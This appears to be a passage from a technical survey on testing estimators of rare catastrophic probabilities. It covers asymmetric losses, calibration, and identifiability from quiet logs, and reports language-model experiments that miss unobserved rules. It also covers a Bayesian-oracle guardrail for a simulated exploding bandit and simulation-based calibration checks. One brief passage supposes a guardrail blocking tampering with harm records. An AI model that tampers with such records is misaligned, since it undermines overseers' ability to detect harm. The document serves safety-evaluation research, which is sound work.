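$$L(p, q) = p^{\alpha - 2} \int_p^q \frac{t - p}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\, dt.$$

The integral adds up a penalty at every probability $t$ between the truth and the estimate, equal to the distance from $t$ to the truth multiplied by a weight, $(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}$, that is largest near zero. The integral covers smaller values of $t$ for an underestimate than for an overestimate by the same factor, so raising $\alpha$ penalizes underestimates more relative to overestimates. The factor in front of the integral keeps the total penalty for a tenfold error about the same whether the truth is $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$.

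At $\alpha = 1.5$ the loss is symmetric. Without the shift $\varepsilon$, an error by a factor of $m$ in either direction costs $2(\sqrt{m} + 1/\sqrt{m} - 2)$. For small probabilities, other values of $\alpha$ reproduce the earlier scores, apart from a scaling factor:

| $\alpha$ | Matching score | 10 times too high | 10 times too low | 1,000 times too low |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | Squared error | 40.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
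| 1 | Kullback-Leibler | 6.7 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| 1.5 | None (symmetric) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 59 |
| 2 | Itakura-Saito | 1.4 | 6.7 | 992 |
| 3 | None | 0.4 | 40.5 | 499,000 |

Without the shift, an estimate of zero would receive an infinite penalty at any $\alpha$ of 1 or more. With it, the penalty for zero is roughly the same as for an estimate of $\varepsilon$, so methods that often return zero score better as $\varepsilon$ grows. Parulekar and Liu used $\varepsilon = 3.5 \times 10^{-12}$ in their comparison at $\alpha = 1.5$. With these values, the penalty for zero is about 1,065 if the true probability is one in a million, but only 30 if it is one in a billion. When they varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude, their main comparisons held across almost all of that range.

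The scorer can also multiply each event's loss by $p^{-\gamma}$. At $\gamma = 1$, an event that is ten times rarer counts ten times as much. But the rarest events often have the least certain reference probabilities. Parulekar and Liu took theirs from Wu and Hilton, who had run each network on about 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a probability of $10^{-9}$ would occur about four times in those runs, so its reference probability would have a relative standard error of 48%. Even a perfect estimator would then appear to make errors, and a high $\gamma$ would magnify them.

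### Intervals

Some estimators give an interval instead of a single number. Testers can score such estimators by coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. A method's 50% intervals should contain it about half the time, and its 95% intervals about 95% of the time.

In one task of the Utopia contest, teams had to estimate the level that a variable would exceed with a probability of one in 10,000, under each of 100 sets of conditions. They also gave a 50% interval for each level and were scored on how close their intervals came to covering 50 of the 100 true values. Buriticá, Hentschel and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Extreme Events*, note that a team could have scored perfectly by giving 50 very narrow intervals and 50 very wide ones. To prevent this, Rohrbeck and colleagues also checked the teams' single-number estimates against the truth and asked for their code.

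Coverage therefore has to be paired with a measure of interval width. For tiny probabilities, that width should be measured in orders of magnitude. An interval from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-3}$ is only about a thousandth wide by subtraction, but it spans nine orders of magnitude and ranges from a trivial risk to a serious one.

Coverage also takes many cases to measure. If the 100 intervals were independent, a perfect method would still cover 40 to 60 of the true values in about 96% of contests. In Utopia they were not independent, because each team built all its intervals from the same data, and one bad modeling choice could shift them all. Overconfidence is hard to detect with few worlds. A method whose 95% intervals contain the truth only 80% of the time still has a one-in-three chance of containing it in all five of five worlds.

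### Many worlds and many events

A single accurate estimate may be luck. An estimator that always outputs "one in a million" would get a perfect score in the two-pump plant. Wu and Hilton tested their methods on 256 events at a time, with true probabilities from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, and compared them with the best constant estimate. If a method can't beat this constant, the test has not shown that the method can distinguish more likely events from less likely ones.

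Averaging over many events can hide errors, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel. Suppose ten of 1,000 plants have a daily disaster risk of $10^{-4}$ and the rest have a risk of $10^{-8}$. A forecaster who gives every plant a risk of $10^{-6}$ is well calibrated, since disasters across all the plants happen at almost exactly that rate. Yet the forecast is a hundred times too low for the ten dangerous plants.

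Allen and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which the outcome follows a bell curve and the forecaster mixes the correct curve with one shifted up or down at random. The biases cancel, so the forecasts pass a standard calibration test. But when the outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding some level, the forecast probability is either 44 times or half the true value.

Even when errors can't cancel, an average can hide a few severe underestimates. Suppose one estimator is exactly right in 95 worlds and a thousand times too low in the other five, while another is twice too high in all 100. Their average Kullback-Leibler divergences, after dividing each by $p$, are almost identical at 0.30 and 0.31. The average error in orders of magnitude favors the first estimator, at 0.15 against 0.30 for the second. The average Itakura-Saito loss strongly favors the second, at 0.19 against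 50 for the first. A tester can avoid depending on one average by also counting severe failures. Parulekar and Liu do this in one of their checks, reporting the share of events that a method underestimated by a factor of a thousand or more.

### False alarms and missed hazards

Whoever scores the estimates has to choose how much worse it is to miss a catastrophe than to block an action needlessly. If it is about 100,000 times as bad, a guardrail should block any action whose probability of catastrophe is above about one in 100,000. An estimate of zero then does no harm when the true probability is one in a million, because the guardrail should allow the action anyway. But if the true probability is one in 10,000, an estimate of zero leads the guardrail to allow an action it should block.

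An error harms only users whose threshold lies between the truth and the estimate, and the harm grows with the distance between their threshold and the truth. The integral in the Shifted-Power Bregman loss adds up this harm over all possible thresholds. Raising $\alpha$ gives more weight to low thresholds, which suit users for whom a missed hazard is far worse than a false alarm.

Parulekar and Liu suggest an $\alpha$ of 1.5 for neutral comparisons, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing the safety of products, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. The audit settings penalize false alarms very lightly. At $\alpha = 3$, calling a one-in-a-million event certain receives a penalty of 0.5, the same as estimating half the true probability. An estimator that calls such events certain could therefore score fairly well and still be useless in a guardrail, because it would block everything.

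The honest probability is the best answer under any proper score, even a lopsided one. Other asymmetric losses favor a cautious answer. In another of the Utopia tasks, teams had to estimate a level that the variable would exceed about once in 200 years. The penalty was 0.9 per unit of underestimation and 0.1 per unit of overestimation, with no penalty for errors within 1%. The true level was 196.6, so the penalty would have been 15.9 for an answer 10% too low and 1.8 for one 10% too high. Under such a loss, forecasters should name a level that they are about 90% sure is high enough. Buriticá and colleagues, who took part, argue that the asymmetry reflects real planning, where people may accept extra costs for better protection. This kind of loss suits the design of a flood wall, but it does not test whether a stated probability is honest.

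The same choice arises in scoring alarms. If an event has a probability of one in a million, a system that never sounds an alarm is right 99.9999% of the time. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025) shows that accuracy and other common measures favor extreme policies like this one as events become rarer. It proposes scoring a detector by the share of hazards it catches divided by $wf + 1 - w$, where $f$ is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm and $w$ is a weight that the institution sets. Suppose one detector catches 90% of hazards with a 1% false alarm rate, and another catches 99% with a 5% rate. The second scores higher at $w = 0.5$, and the first at $w = 0.99$.

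This formula omits the event's probability. Nikolopoulos justifies the omission by arguing that in areas such as financial supervision, the harm from missing an event grows roughly in proportion to its rarity. That may be true of a default in a supposedly safe loan portfolio, but a flood does the same damage however unlikely it was.

The choice of penalties can also determine which estimator scores best. In two of the three networks that Parulekar and Liu tested, the top two methods swapped places when $\alpha$ rose from 1.5 to 2. A tester who sets $\alpha$ after seeing the estimates may therefore be choosing which method ranks first.

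## What data can reveal about a catastrophe they do not contain

Most records of a dangerous system contain no catastrophe. How much such a record shows depends on how likely a dangerous system was to produce it. If each sample, such as a day of operation or one run of a simulator, contains an event with probability $r$, the chance that $N$ independent samples contain none is $(1-r)^N$.

The common cause in the three-safeguard world occurs with probability $10^{-5}$ a day, so there is a 90% chance that a log of 10,000 days contains no occurrence of it. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a log of about 300,000 days, or 820 years.

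Clustering makes a miss more likely. Aguilar Martín notes that without independence, the formula becomes a product of terms $1-r_i$, where $r_i$ is the chance that sample $i$ contains the event if all earlier samples missed it. If corrupted updates arrive a tenth as often but each stays in place for ten days, the safeguards are down on the same share of days as before. However, a 10,000-day log now has a 99% chance of containing none of those days.

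### Models that the data cannot separate

In Aguilar Martín's simulation, a cart moves along a track with a wall at position 8. Suppose two programs predict the cart's motion and differ only in that one includes the wall and the other lets the cart roll through. If none of the sampled runs reached the wall, both programs predict the same position and velocity at every sampled step. They therefore get the same accuracy, average error, likelihood and any other score that depends only on those predictions. A third program that puts the wall at position 9 would also get the same scores.

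A stricter test does not distinguish between programs that fit the data equally well. When Aguilar Martín varied the permitted error from $10^{-9}$ to 0.3, the same share of runs exposed the missing wall. Any reason to prefer the correct program must come from the prior (how plausible each program was before the data were seen) or from outside information, such as a drawing of the track.

More runs would eventually hit the wall, but some questions can't be settled by collecting more of the same data. A probability is identifiable within a hypothesis class, the set of worlds the estimator considers, if enough data would single out its true value. Suppose the three-safeguard log records only each safeguard's total number of failures, without dates. Over time, these totals would show that each safeguard is down on 1.001% of days. That figure fits both a plant with no common cause, where the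 probability of a disaster is one in a million per day, and a plant where the safeguards only fail together, where it is 1.001%. These probabilities differ by a factor of ten thousand, and another thousand years of totals would not show which is correct. Adding dates to the log would make the probability identifiable.

Some gaps of this kind are harmless. In another of Aguilar Martín's simulators, a moving point freezes just before it enters a sticky patch, so no run ever contains a position inside the patch. No amount of data can distinguish two programs that disagree only about what would happen inside it. But a planner using either program never reaches the patch, so the disagreement does not affect its results.

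### A perfect reasoner after 10,000 quiet days

When events happen by chance, a log with no catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, because a plant whose safeguards can fail from a common cause is slightly less likely to produce such a log. In the three-safeguard world, Bayes' rule gives the exact strength of this evidence.

Suppose a perfect reasoner knows that each safeguard fails on its own with probability $q = 0.01$ a day. It does not know whether the plant has a common cause of failure, but it knows that any such cause would strike with probability $c = 10^{-5}$ a day. The probability of $N$ days without a disaster is $(1-q^3)^N$ if there is no common cause and $(1-c)^N(1-q^3)^N$ if there is one. The second probability is smaller by a factor of $(1-c)^N$, which is the chance that an existing common cause never strikes in $N$ days. For 10,000 days, this factor is 0.905.

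The rest of the log cannot change this ratio. It will contain about 300 failures of individual safeguards, and on about three days two safeguards will fail together. These failures are equally likely in both kinds of plant, because the safeguards behave identically on days without the common cause.

If the reasoner starts with even odds on the common cause, its posterior probability after the quiet log is

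$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.905}{0.5 \times 0.905 + 0.5} \approx 0.475.$$

The posterior predictive probability of a disaster on the next day is the average over the two possibilities:

$$0.475 \times 1.1 \times 10^{-5} + 0.525 \times 10^{-6} \approx 5.75 \times 10^{-6}.$$

The estimate is too low if the common cause exists and too high if it does not, and the prior determines by how much:

| Prior chance of a common cause | Chance after the quiet log | Estimated daily probability of disaster | Error if the cause exists | Error if it does not |
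|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.9% | $1.09 \times 10^{-6}$ | 10 times too low | 1.1 times too high |
| 10% | 9.1% | $1.91 \times 10^{-6}$ | 5.7 times too low | 1.9 times too high |
| 50% | 47.5% | $5.75 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.9 times too low | 5.8 times too high |
| 90% | 89.1% | $9.91 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.1 times too low | 9.9 times too high |

Here the prior affects the estimate far more than the log does. Moving from a 1% prior to even odds multiplies the estimate by more than five, while the log changes it by less than 10% in every row.

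Even observing a disaster may not be enough to establish whether a plant has a common cause. If one of the 10,000 days had ended in disaster, the evidence would favor a common cause by a factor of about ten. A reasoner with even prior odds would then estimate $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$, close to the truth for a plant with the cause. With a 1% prior, the estimate would rise only to $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$, still almost six times too low for such a plant.

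### Wrong in every world but calibrated across them

The estimate of $5.75 \times 10^{-6}$ is the right answer to give, even though it is not the true probability in either kind of plant. Suppose a tester builds two million plants, puts a common cause in half of them and runs each for 10,000 days. About 896,000 plants with the cause and 990,000 without it will have quiet logs. On the next day, the tester can expect about ten disasters among the quiet plants with the cause and one among those without it, or about eleven in total. The reasoner gives each of these 1,886,000 quiet plants a probability of $5.75 \times 10^{-6}$, which also adds up to about eleven expected disasters.

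This agreement holds for any prior and any log, because the posterior predictive probability is by definition the average true probability among worlds that produce the same data. But it requires the tester to draw worlds in the proportions the reasoner assumes. If only 1% of the plants had a common cause, a reasoner who assumed even odds would predict about five times too many disasters.

Scoring on a single world can therefore reward the wrong method. In a plant without a common cause, an estimator that ignores common causes and multiplies the three failure rates gets the correct answer, $10^{-6}$, while the ideal reasoner's answer appears almost six times too high. A fair test draws many worlds from a specified distribution, gives the estimator that distribution, and compares its answer with the posterior predictive probability. Potash's questions to language models came close to this,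 since he calculated the correct answers from the same evidence that the models received.

The tester can still report the distance from the truth, as long as it is split in two. Let $p$ be the true probability, $q$ the estimate and $m$ the posterior predictive probability. Averaged over the worlds that fit the log, the Kullback-Leibler divergence separates exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(m \,\|\, q).$$

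The first term on the right is the divergence that comes from not knowing which world produced the log, and no estimator can avoid it. The second is the estimator's own error. With even prior odds, an estimator that returns $10^{-6}$ has an average divergence of $7.8 \times 10^{-6}$, of which about a third, $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$, is unavoidable.

If the estimator has its own prior, as a language model does, the tester can check how its estimate changes with the data. Suppose its prior covers only the two possible kinds of plant, and its estimate before seeing the log is $2 \times 10^{-6}$. That implies a 10% prior probability of the common cause, so after 10,000 quiet days the estimate should fall to $1.91 \times 10^{-6}$. An estimator that drops to $10^{-6}$ has ruled out the common cause, which the quiet log does not justify.

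### Programs that never saw the wall

Aguilar Martín tested what less ideal learners do after a miss. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini write programs that predict the motion of simulated systems. The systems were the cart, a pendulum that hits a hard stop at a certain angle, and a point that moves in a plane with two sticky patches. The language model received a description of the system and 40 random runs. Its program passed if it matched every step of those runs to within $10^{-9}$. Otherwise, the model received the errors and could revise the program.

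Given a complete description, both models wrote correct programs every time. In the main experiments, Aguilar Martín left the wall, the stop or the patches out of the description. With the wall at position 8, about 1.14% of random runs reach it, so a sample of 40 runs should miss it about 63% of the time. Of 40 independent samples, 20 missed it, which is within the range expected by chance. The 20 programs written from those samples all passed, and none contained a wall. In a larger check without language models, a program lacking the wall passed 66.7% of 300 tests, compared with the 66.2% predicted from a separate count of wall contacts.

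The cart can earn a small reward on the left of the track, while a larger one lies on the right, behind the wall. When a planner used one of the faulty programs, which left out the wall, it drove the cart right, and the cart stayed pinned against the wall. With a hand-written program that also left out the wall, the planner's average reward was 0.02, compared with 17.77 for a planner that had the true rules.

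An ordinary linear regression had the same fault as the language models. Aguilar Martín fitted one to a sample without wall contacts. It reproduced the cart's free motion almost perfectly and passed the same test, but predicted that the cart would roll straight through the wall.

When the sample did contain a contact, the language models wrote the rule exactly in 105 of 111 attempts across the cart and the pendulum. Two of the other six attempts produced rules that worked only near the observed contacts, and the test rejected them. The remaining four included the pendulum's real stop but added an imaginary one on the other side, where their samples had no data to contradict it, and all four passed the test. Many of the 111 attempts reused the same random runs, so they are not independent. Counting each set of runs once per simulator gives 56 sets, and for 50 of them every attempt was exact.

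This result is better than the one from Aguilar Martín's board games, where the same family of models did not infer a missing tie-break rule from examples. He suggests that a sudden jump in a series of numbers is easier to learn from than a symbolic rule.

### Evidence that the learner failed to use

The sticky patches were much harder. A wall's position is one number, but a patch is a region of the plane whose shape, location and size must all be inferred. None of the 156 attempts with contacts in their samples recovered the rule. These attempts covered circular patches, square patches, and a version with extra guidance and three times the budget for revisions. In the first set of 76, half of the programs used a straight boundary instead of a circle.

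Here the data often contained enough information to recover the circle. Aguilar Martín fitted a circle to the observed contacts by standard least squares and found the center and radius to within 0.1 on 12 of 20 samples. He then changed the starting positions so that the same number of contacts covered more of the circle. The calculation now worked on all 20 samples, while the language model still failed on every one. Telling the model that the region was a circle did not help. When he also supplied the location, it inferred the exact radius in all 20 attempts.

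The circle fit has a built-in advantage because it is restricted to circles. Even among circles, only 6 of the original 20 samples ruled out every circle that differed from the true one by more than 0.1. With the wider coverage, 18 did. If any shape is allowed, none of the samples identified the patch, because the polygon joining the outermost contacts fitted each sample equally well. Whether a learner failed or lacked evidence therefore depends on which worlds were reasonable candidates.

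### Where the test looked

Retesting programs on a fresh sample offers limited protection. Aguilar Martín retested 650 programs that had passed on their original runs, using 40 new runs for each, and 40 of the programs failed. If a program lacks a rule because its first sample missed it, the second sample is just as likely to miss it. When each run has probability $r$ of showing the rule, both samples miss it with probability $(1-r)^{80}$. This is 40% for the wall at position 8 and 99.992% for an event that occurs in one run in a million.

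The test also covered few of the situations that mattered to the planner. For programs whose predictions change gradually from one situation to the next, Aguilar Martín could calculate a region where passing the test rules out, with high confidence, any error as large as the missing wall's. Only 1.9% of the misled planner's requests for a predicted next step fell within that region, because random runs mostly stay near the start while the planner searches far ahead for large rewards. The guarantee would not cover the wall in any case, because a wall changes the motion abruptly.

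Data from skilled behavior can reveal errors that random data miss. Aguilar Martín built a small game with hidden information in which a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but a planner using the program lost every game. Replacing one of the random games with one played by a trusted planner exposed four errors. Operators of a real plant may not have this option, because collecting data near a catastrophe could cause one.

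These simulators are small, with at most four numbers describing the state of each system. Aguilar Martín, the paper's only author, designed them to exhibit this failure, so the results show that it can happen but not how common it is. OpenAI has since released stronger models that may do better with the patches, but any estimate they made about a wall that their samples never touched would still be a guess.

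### Good predictions from the wrong mechanism

An estimator can also predict everyday events well while modeling their causes incorrectly, as when it assumes that safeguards fail independently in the three-safeguard world. Two benchmarks from May 2026 scored prediction and understanding of causes separately.

In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed language models in a simulated laboratory of crystals. Each crystal has properties, such as temperature and radiation, that influence one another and the crystal's resonance frequency. The program hides the equations from the model and draws new ones for every trial. The model receives past measurements and may also be able to adjust one crystal and observe the effects. It must then predict a second crystal's frequency from its other properties and list which properties influence which. The list's score balances the share of claimed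 links that are real against the share of real links found, and a perfect score is 1.

With six variables and only past measurements, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of trials, but the links in its causal model scored 0.471. When it could also run experiments, its accuracy fell to 80% and its score for links rose to 0.80. A tester who looked only at predictions would have preferred GPT-5.2 without experiments, even though its causal model was worse.

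The two scores can diverge because predicting the second crystal's frequency requires only the equation for frequency. The model receives the crystal's other properties as inputs, so it doesn't need the equations for how they affect each other. It does need those equations to predict what happens when someone changes the temperature, because the change alters other properties, which then affect each other.

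Better data did not always improve both scores. Yang, Zhang and colleagues gave the smaller GPT-5 mini the results of well-chosen experiments instead of letting it choose its own. In worlds with four variables, its accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but its link score fell. When it chose its own experiments, it often stopped too early. Both successful and failed runs left about half of the permitted experiments unused, and failed runs tended to end with a theory that contradicted the data already collected. Adding a step to check the theory against those data raised accuracy from 48% to 60%. These worlds had only three to seven variables and mostly linear equations, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

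*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. A model could release test particles for up to 16 rounds and observe their paths with added noise. It then submitted a short explanation of the law and a program to predict new paths. Another language model graded the explanation from 0 to 1 against human-written criteria. To pass a world, a model needed an explanation score of at least 0.9 and a prediction error below 10% of the variance in the particles' paths.

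The two strongest models had different profiles:

| Model | Prediction error | Explanation score | Worlds passed per attempt | Worlds passed within five attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.002 | 0.59 | 21.7% | 36.4% |

GPT-5.5's prediction error was a fifth of Opus 4.7's, but their explanation scores were too close to rank the two models. Those scores also came from a single grader in the same model family as Opus.

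A wrong law can predict well. In one submission, the model Qwen3.5 proposed an ordinary inverse-square law for a world where attraction weakens unusually slowly with distance. After fitting one constant, its program predicted the test particles' positions with a mean squared error of only 0.0005, because the two laws gave nearly the same paths over the tested distances. The grader gave the explanation 0.5 because it missed the slower weakening. The predictions would separate at much greater distances, but a user could not tell that from the test score.

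The models' choice of experiments could also hide a mechanism. In one world, the force regularly switches between attraction and repulsion. Opus 4.7 discovered this in a run where it observed particles for long periods. In another run, it observed them very briefly, saw only attraction, and confidently submitted a law without the reversals. More measurements of the same short length would have increased its confidence without exposing the error.

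*CausalGame* (2026) reports that 30 language models consistently failed to uncover the underlying mechanism across 14 simulated research scenarios and were misled by correlations. Hidden confounders were among the main difficulties. These are unobserved factors that influence several observed ones, as the common cause influences the three safeguards.

*DiscoverPhysics* includes a world in which ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 proposed hidden particles in any run, and their predictions also failed. Opus 4.7 compensated by exaggerating the pull of the visible particles, while GPT-5.5 added a general force toward the center. In one run, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could explain and attributed the difference to noise and chaotic motion.

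## Checking approximate Bayesian inference against exact answers

A perfect reasoner with two kinds of plant to consider can apply Bayes' rule exactly. An estimator for a real system may face billions of hypotheses, so it has to approximate the posterior, for example by sampling hypotheses and averaging their predictions. In Bengio and colleagues' design for Scientist AI, one trained network proposes a small set of explanations, and the Predictor can average over them.

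When harm is unlikely, such a sample can give a very wrong answer. Suppose someone proposes a software update for the three-safeguard plant. Under one explanation of how the plant works, which has a posterior probability of 0.1%, the update has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Under all the others, the chance is one in a million. The exact posterior predictive probability is

$$0.001 \times 0.01 + 0.999 \times 10^{-6} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}.$$

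A sample of 100 explanations has a 90% chance of omitting the dangerous one, and the estimate is then $10^{-6}$, one-eleventh of the true value. If the sample includes the dangerous explanation once, the estimate is about $10^{-4}$, nine times the true value. Testers can measure these errors in any world where they can list every explanation.

### The exploding bandit

A small world also lets a tester check whether a guardrail with exact inference prevents harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) does this with a simulated slot machine that can explode.

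The machine has 10 arms, and an agent can pull one per step for up to 25 steps. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent can see. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of these features it has, and each pull adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible vectors as equally likely and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each pull. It chooses arms at random but favors those with higher expected rewards.

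If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, which Bengio and colleagues count as a death. They set the threshold to the best arm's mean reward, averaged over randomly generated machines, which is about 4.1. The most rewarding arms are therefore also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

A guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion is above a limit $C$. If it forbids all ten, the episode ends. The experiment compared four ways of making the estimate:

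- The "cheating" guardrail uses the true hidden vector.
- The posterior predictive guardrail averages over all 1,024 vectors, weighted by their posterior probabilities.
- The product guardrail finds the vector with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability, then uses that vector's harm probability.
- The cautious-set guardrail uses the highest harm probability given by any vector in a set of plausible ones.

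The theory behind the product guardrail assumes that observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. That assumption, which the cautious-set guardrail does not require, fails here because the agent's choice of arm depends on earlier rewards.

### The harm bound

The cautious set depends on a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. To build the set, rank the theories by posterior probability, $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots$, and include the $n$th theory if

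$$w_n \ge \alpha\,(w_1 + \dots + w_n).$$

For example, if four theories have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, then $\alpha = 0.1$ admits only the first two. A smaller $\alpha$ also admits less plausible theories.

Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $P(\tau^*)$ its prior probability and $\delta$ the chance of failure that the designer will accept. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

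$$P(H \mid \tau^*, D, a) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in S_\alpha} P(H \mid \tau, D, a)$$

at every step and for every action $a$, where $H$ is harm, $D$ is the data so far and $S_\alpha$ is the cautious set. In words, the true probability of harm is never higher than the most pessimistic estimate in the set.

The proof shows that the true theory is unlikely ever to drop out of the set. Misleading data can reduce its posterior probability, but the reciprocal of that probability does not rise on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the reciprocal has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever growing by a factor of $1/\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$, and therefore stays above $\alpha$. Any theory with a posterior of at least $\alpha$ belongs to the set, because the sum $w_1 + \dots + w_n$ cannot exceed 1.

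In the bandit, each vector has a prior probability of 1/1,024. With a 5% failure allowance, the condition requires $\alpha$ to be below $0.05/1{,}024$, or about $4.9 \times 10^{-5}$.

This protection makes the guardrail very cautious. With $\alpha$ that small, the cautious set for the software update would include the explanation with a posterior of 0.1%. The guardrail would then put the probability of a disaster at 1%, about 900 times the posterior predictive probability.

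With a small $\alpha$, the set can also include theories that the data cannot distinguish. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when someone records harm. While the records are accurate, both fit the data equally well. If $\alpha$ is small enough to keep both, a guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided that tampering counts as harm under the theory that predicts actual harm.

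### Deaths, rewards and underestimates

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes. With the cheating guardrail, the agent almost never died when $C$ was small but often died at $C = 0.1$, as expected, since an agent that takes a 10% risk of death on each of 25 pulls has a 93% chance of dying. With the posterior predictive guardrail, the agent never died when $C$ was small. At larger values it died frequently and generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

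When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the cautious-set guardrail rejected almost every action, so both deaths and rewards were low. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. Raising $\alpha$ increased rewards up to a point, but at $C = 0.1$, raising it further made the agent die too early to collect them. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like the posterior predictive one. The product guardrail was about as conservative as the cautious-set guardrail with a low $\alpha$.

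In a separate run without rejections or deaths, Bengio and colleagues compared the cautious set's highest estimate with the true harm probability. The theorem guarantees that the estimate is at least as high as the true probability in at least a share $1 - 1{,}024\,\alpha$ of cases. At $\alpha = 0.01$ this bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The estimates were high enough far more often than the theorem required, but for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually produced an underestimate. The good overall rate came from less dangerous actions, so a tester who looked only at that rate would have missed the most important failures.

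The true vector is always among the 1,024 that the agent considers, so the experiment does not test what happens when all of the agent's theories are wrong. Its harms are also not rare. An arm with an average reward of 2 explodes on about 2% of pulls, and one with an average reward of 4 explodes on about 45%. Even an arm with no rewarding features explodes on about 2 in 100,000 pulls.

Raising the threshold would turn the bandit into a rare-event test. At a threshold of 9, an arm with an average reward of 4 would explode with probability $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. Deaths would then be too rare for the tester to learn much by counting them, so they would have to compare the estimates directly with the exact probabilities.

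### Simulation-based calibration

The bandit's agent updates all 1,024 probabilities exactly. When there are too many hypotheses to do this, Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior, and they list the effect of the network's errors as an open problem. A tester can look for these errors even without knowing the exact posterior.

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a method that uses many simulated worlds. For a plant whose common cause strikes at an unknown daily rate $c$, it works as follows:

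1. Draw a value of $c$ from the prior.
2. Simulate a log from a plant with that value.
3. Give the log to the inference algorithm and collect, say, 100 draws from its posterior for $c$.
4. Count how many of those draws are below the true value. This count is the rank, from 0 to 100.
5. Repeat the process many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the algorithm is correct, the true value and the algorithm's draws all come from the same distribution given the log, so all 101 ranks are equally likely. If the algorithm's posteriors are too narrow, the true value often falls outside them and the histogram of ranks is U-shaped. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and posteriors that are too high produce too many low ranks.

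The method has a serious weakness for rare events because it gives each draw from the prior equal weight. Suppose one plant in a thousand has a dangerous common cause of failure, and an algorithm always ignores that possibility. A test with 1,000 simulated plants has a 37% chance of containing no such plant. If it contains one, only one rank in the histogram is misplaced.

One of Talts and colleagues' own examples shows the problem. They tested INLA, a fast approximation, on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, using 1,000 simulated surveys. The ranks were nearly uniform, with a slight excess of low ones. They concluded that INLA was a good approximation for a country like Kenya, where prevalence is about 5.4%, but would be inappropriate for Australia, where it is 0.1%, because a survey there would find too few cases. But their prior gives the baseline log-odds a mean of −2.5 and a standard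 deviation of 1.5, so only about two in 1,000 simulated surveys would have a baseline prevalence of 0.1% or less, and INLA could fail in both while leaving the histogram of ranks almost unchanged.

An algorithm can pass even if it ignores the data. If it always returns the prior, the true value and the algorithm's draws still come from the same distribution, so the ranks are uniform. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) shows that testers can catch this by also ranking quantities that depend on the data, such as the likelihood. In a test with three data points, ranking the likelihood took a handful of simulations to detect an algorithm that ignored all three, and about 20 to detect one that ignored a single point.

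When the inference ignored one of 20 data points, the likelihood of the full dataset showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations. The likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the error much sooner. In a plant's log, the most important evidence about a rare event may be a single day out of 10,000, and a tester would have to know which day to check.

### Checks aimed at one quantity or one dataset

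Modrák and colleagues recommend adding quantities that matter for the model's purpose. For example, a tester could rank the probability of a disaster tomorrow. But a rank depends only on order. If the true probability is above all 100 draws, its rank is 100 whether it exceeds the highest draw by 1% or by a factor of a thousand. Ranking the logarithm of the probability instead would not help, because taking logarithms leaves the order unchanged.

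The tester can also restrict the check to certain data, such as logs without a disaster. A correct algorithm has uniform ranks within any group of simulations chosen by their data. Checking groups separately can reveal errors that cancel when the groups are combined, such as too many low ranks in one and too many high ranks in another. But the tester must not select simulations by their hidden truth. For example, among plants that have a common cause, even a perfect reasoner's estimates after a quiet log are too low.

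Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, focus the check on a dataset the user has already observed. They draw parameters from the algorithm's posterior for that dataset, instead of from the prior, and simulate additional data from each draw. The algorithm then analyzes the original and simulated data together, and the tester ranks the parameter values used in the simulation among the new posterior draws.

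One study checked calibration on a model of 50 groups with five measurements each, written in two mathematically equivalent ways. In 500 simulations from the prior, neither version showed a noticeable problem. The study then ran 500 simulations for each of two specific datasets. For one dataset, the first version was well calibrated, but the second version's posteriors had upper tails that were too thin. For the other, the first version had clear problems. The software's standard checks had also issued warnings, but these did not give the direction or size of the errors.

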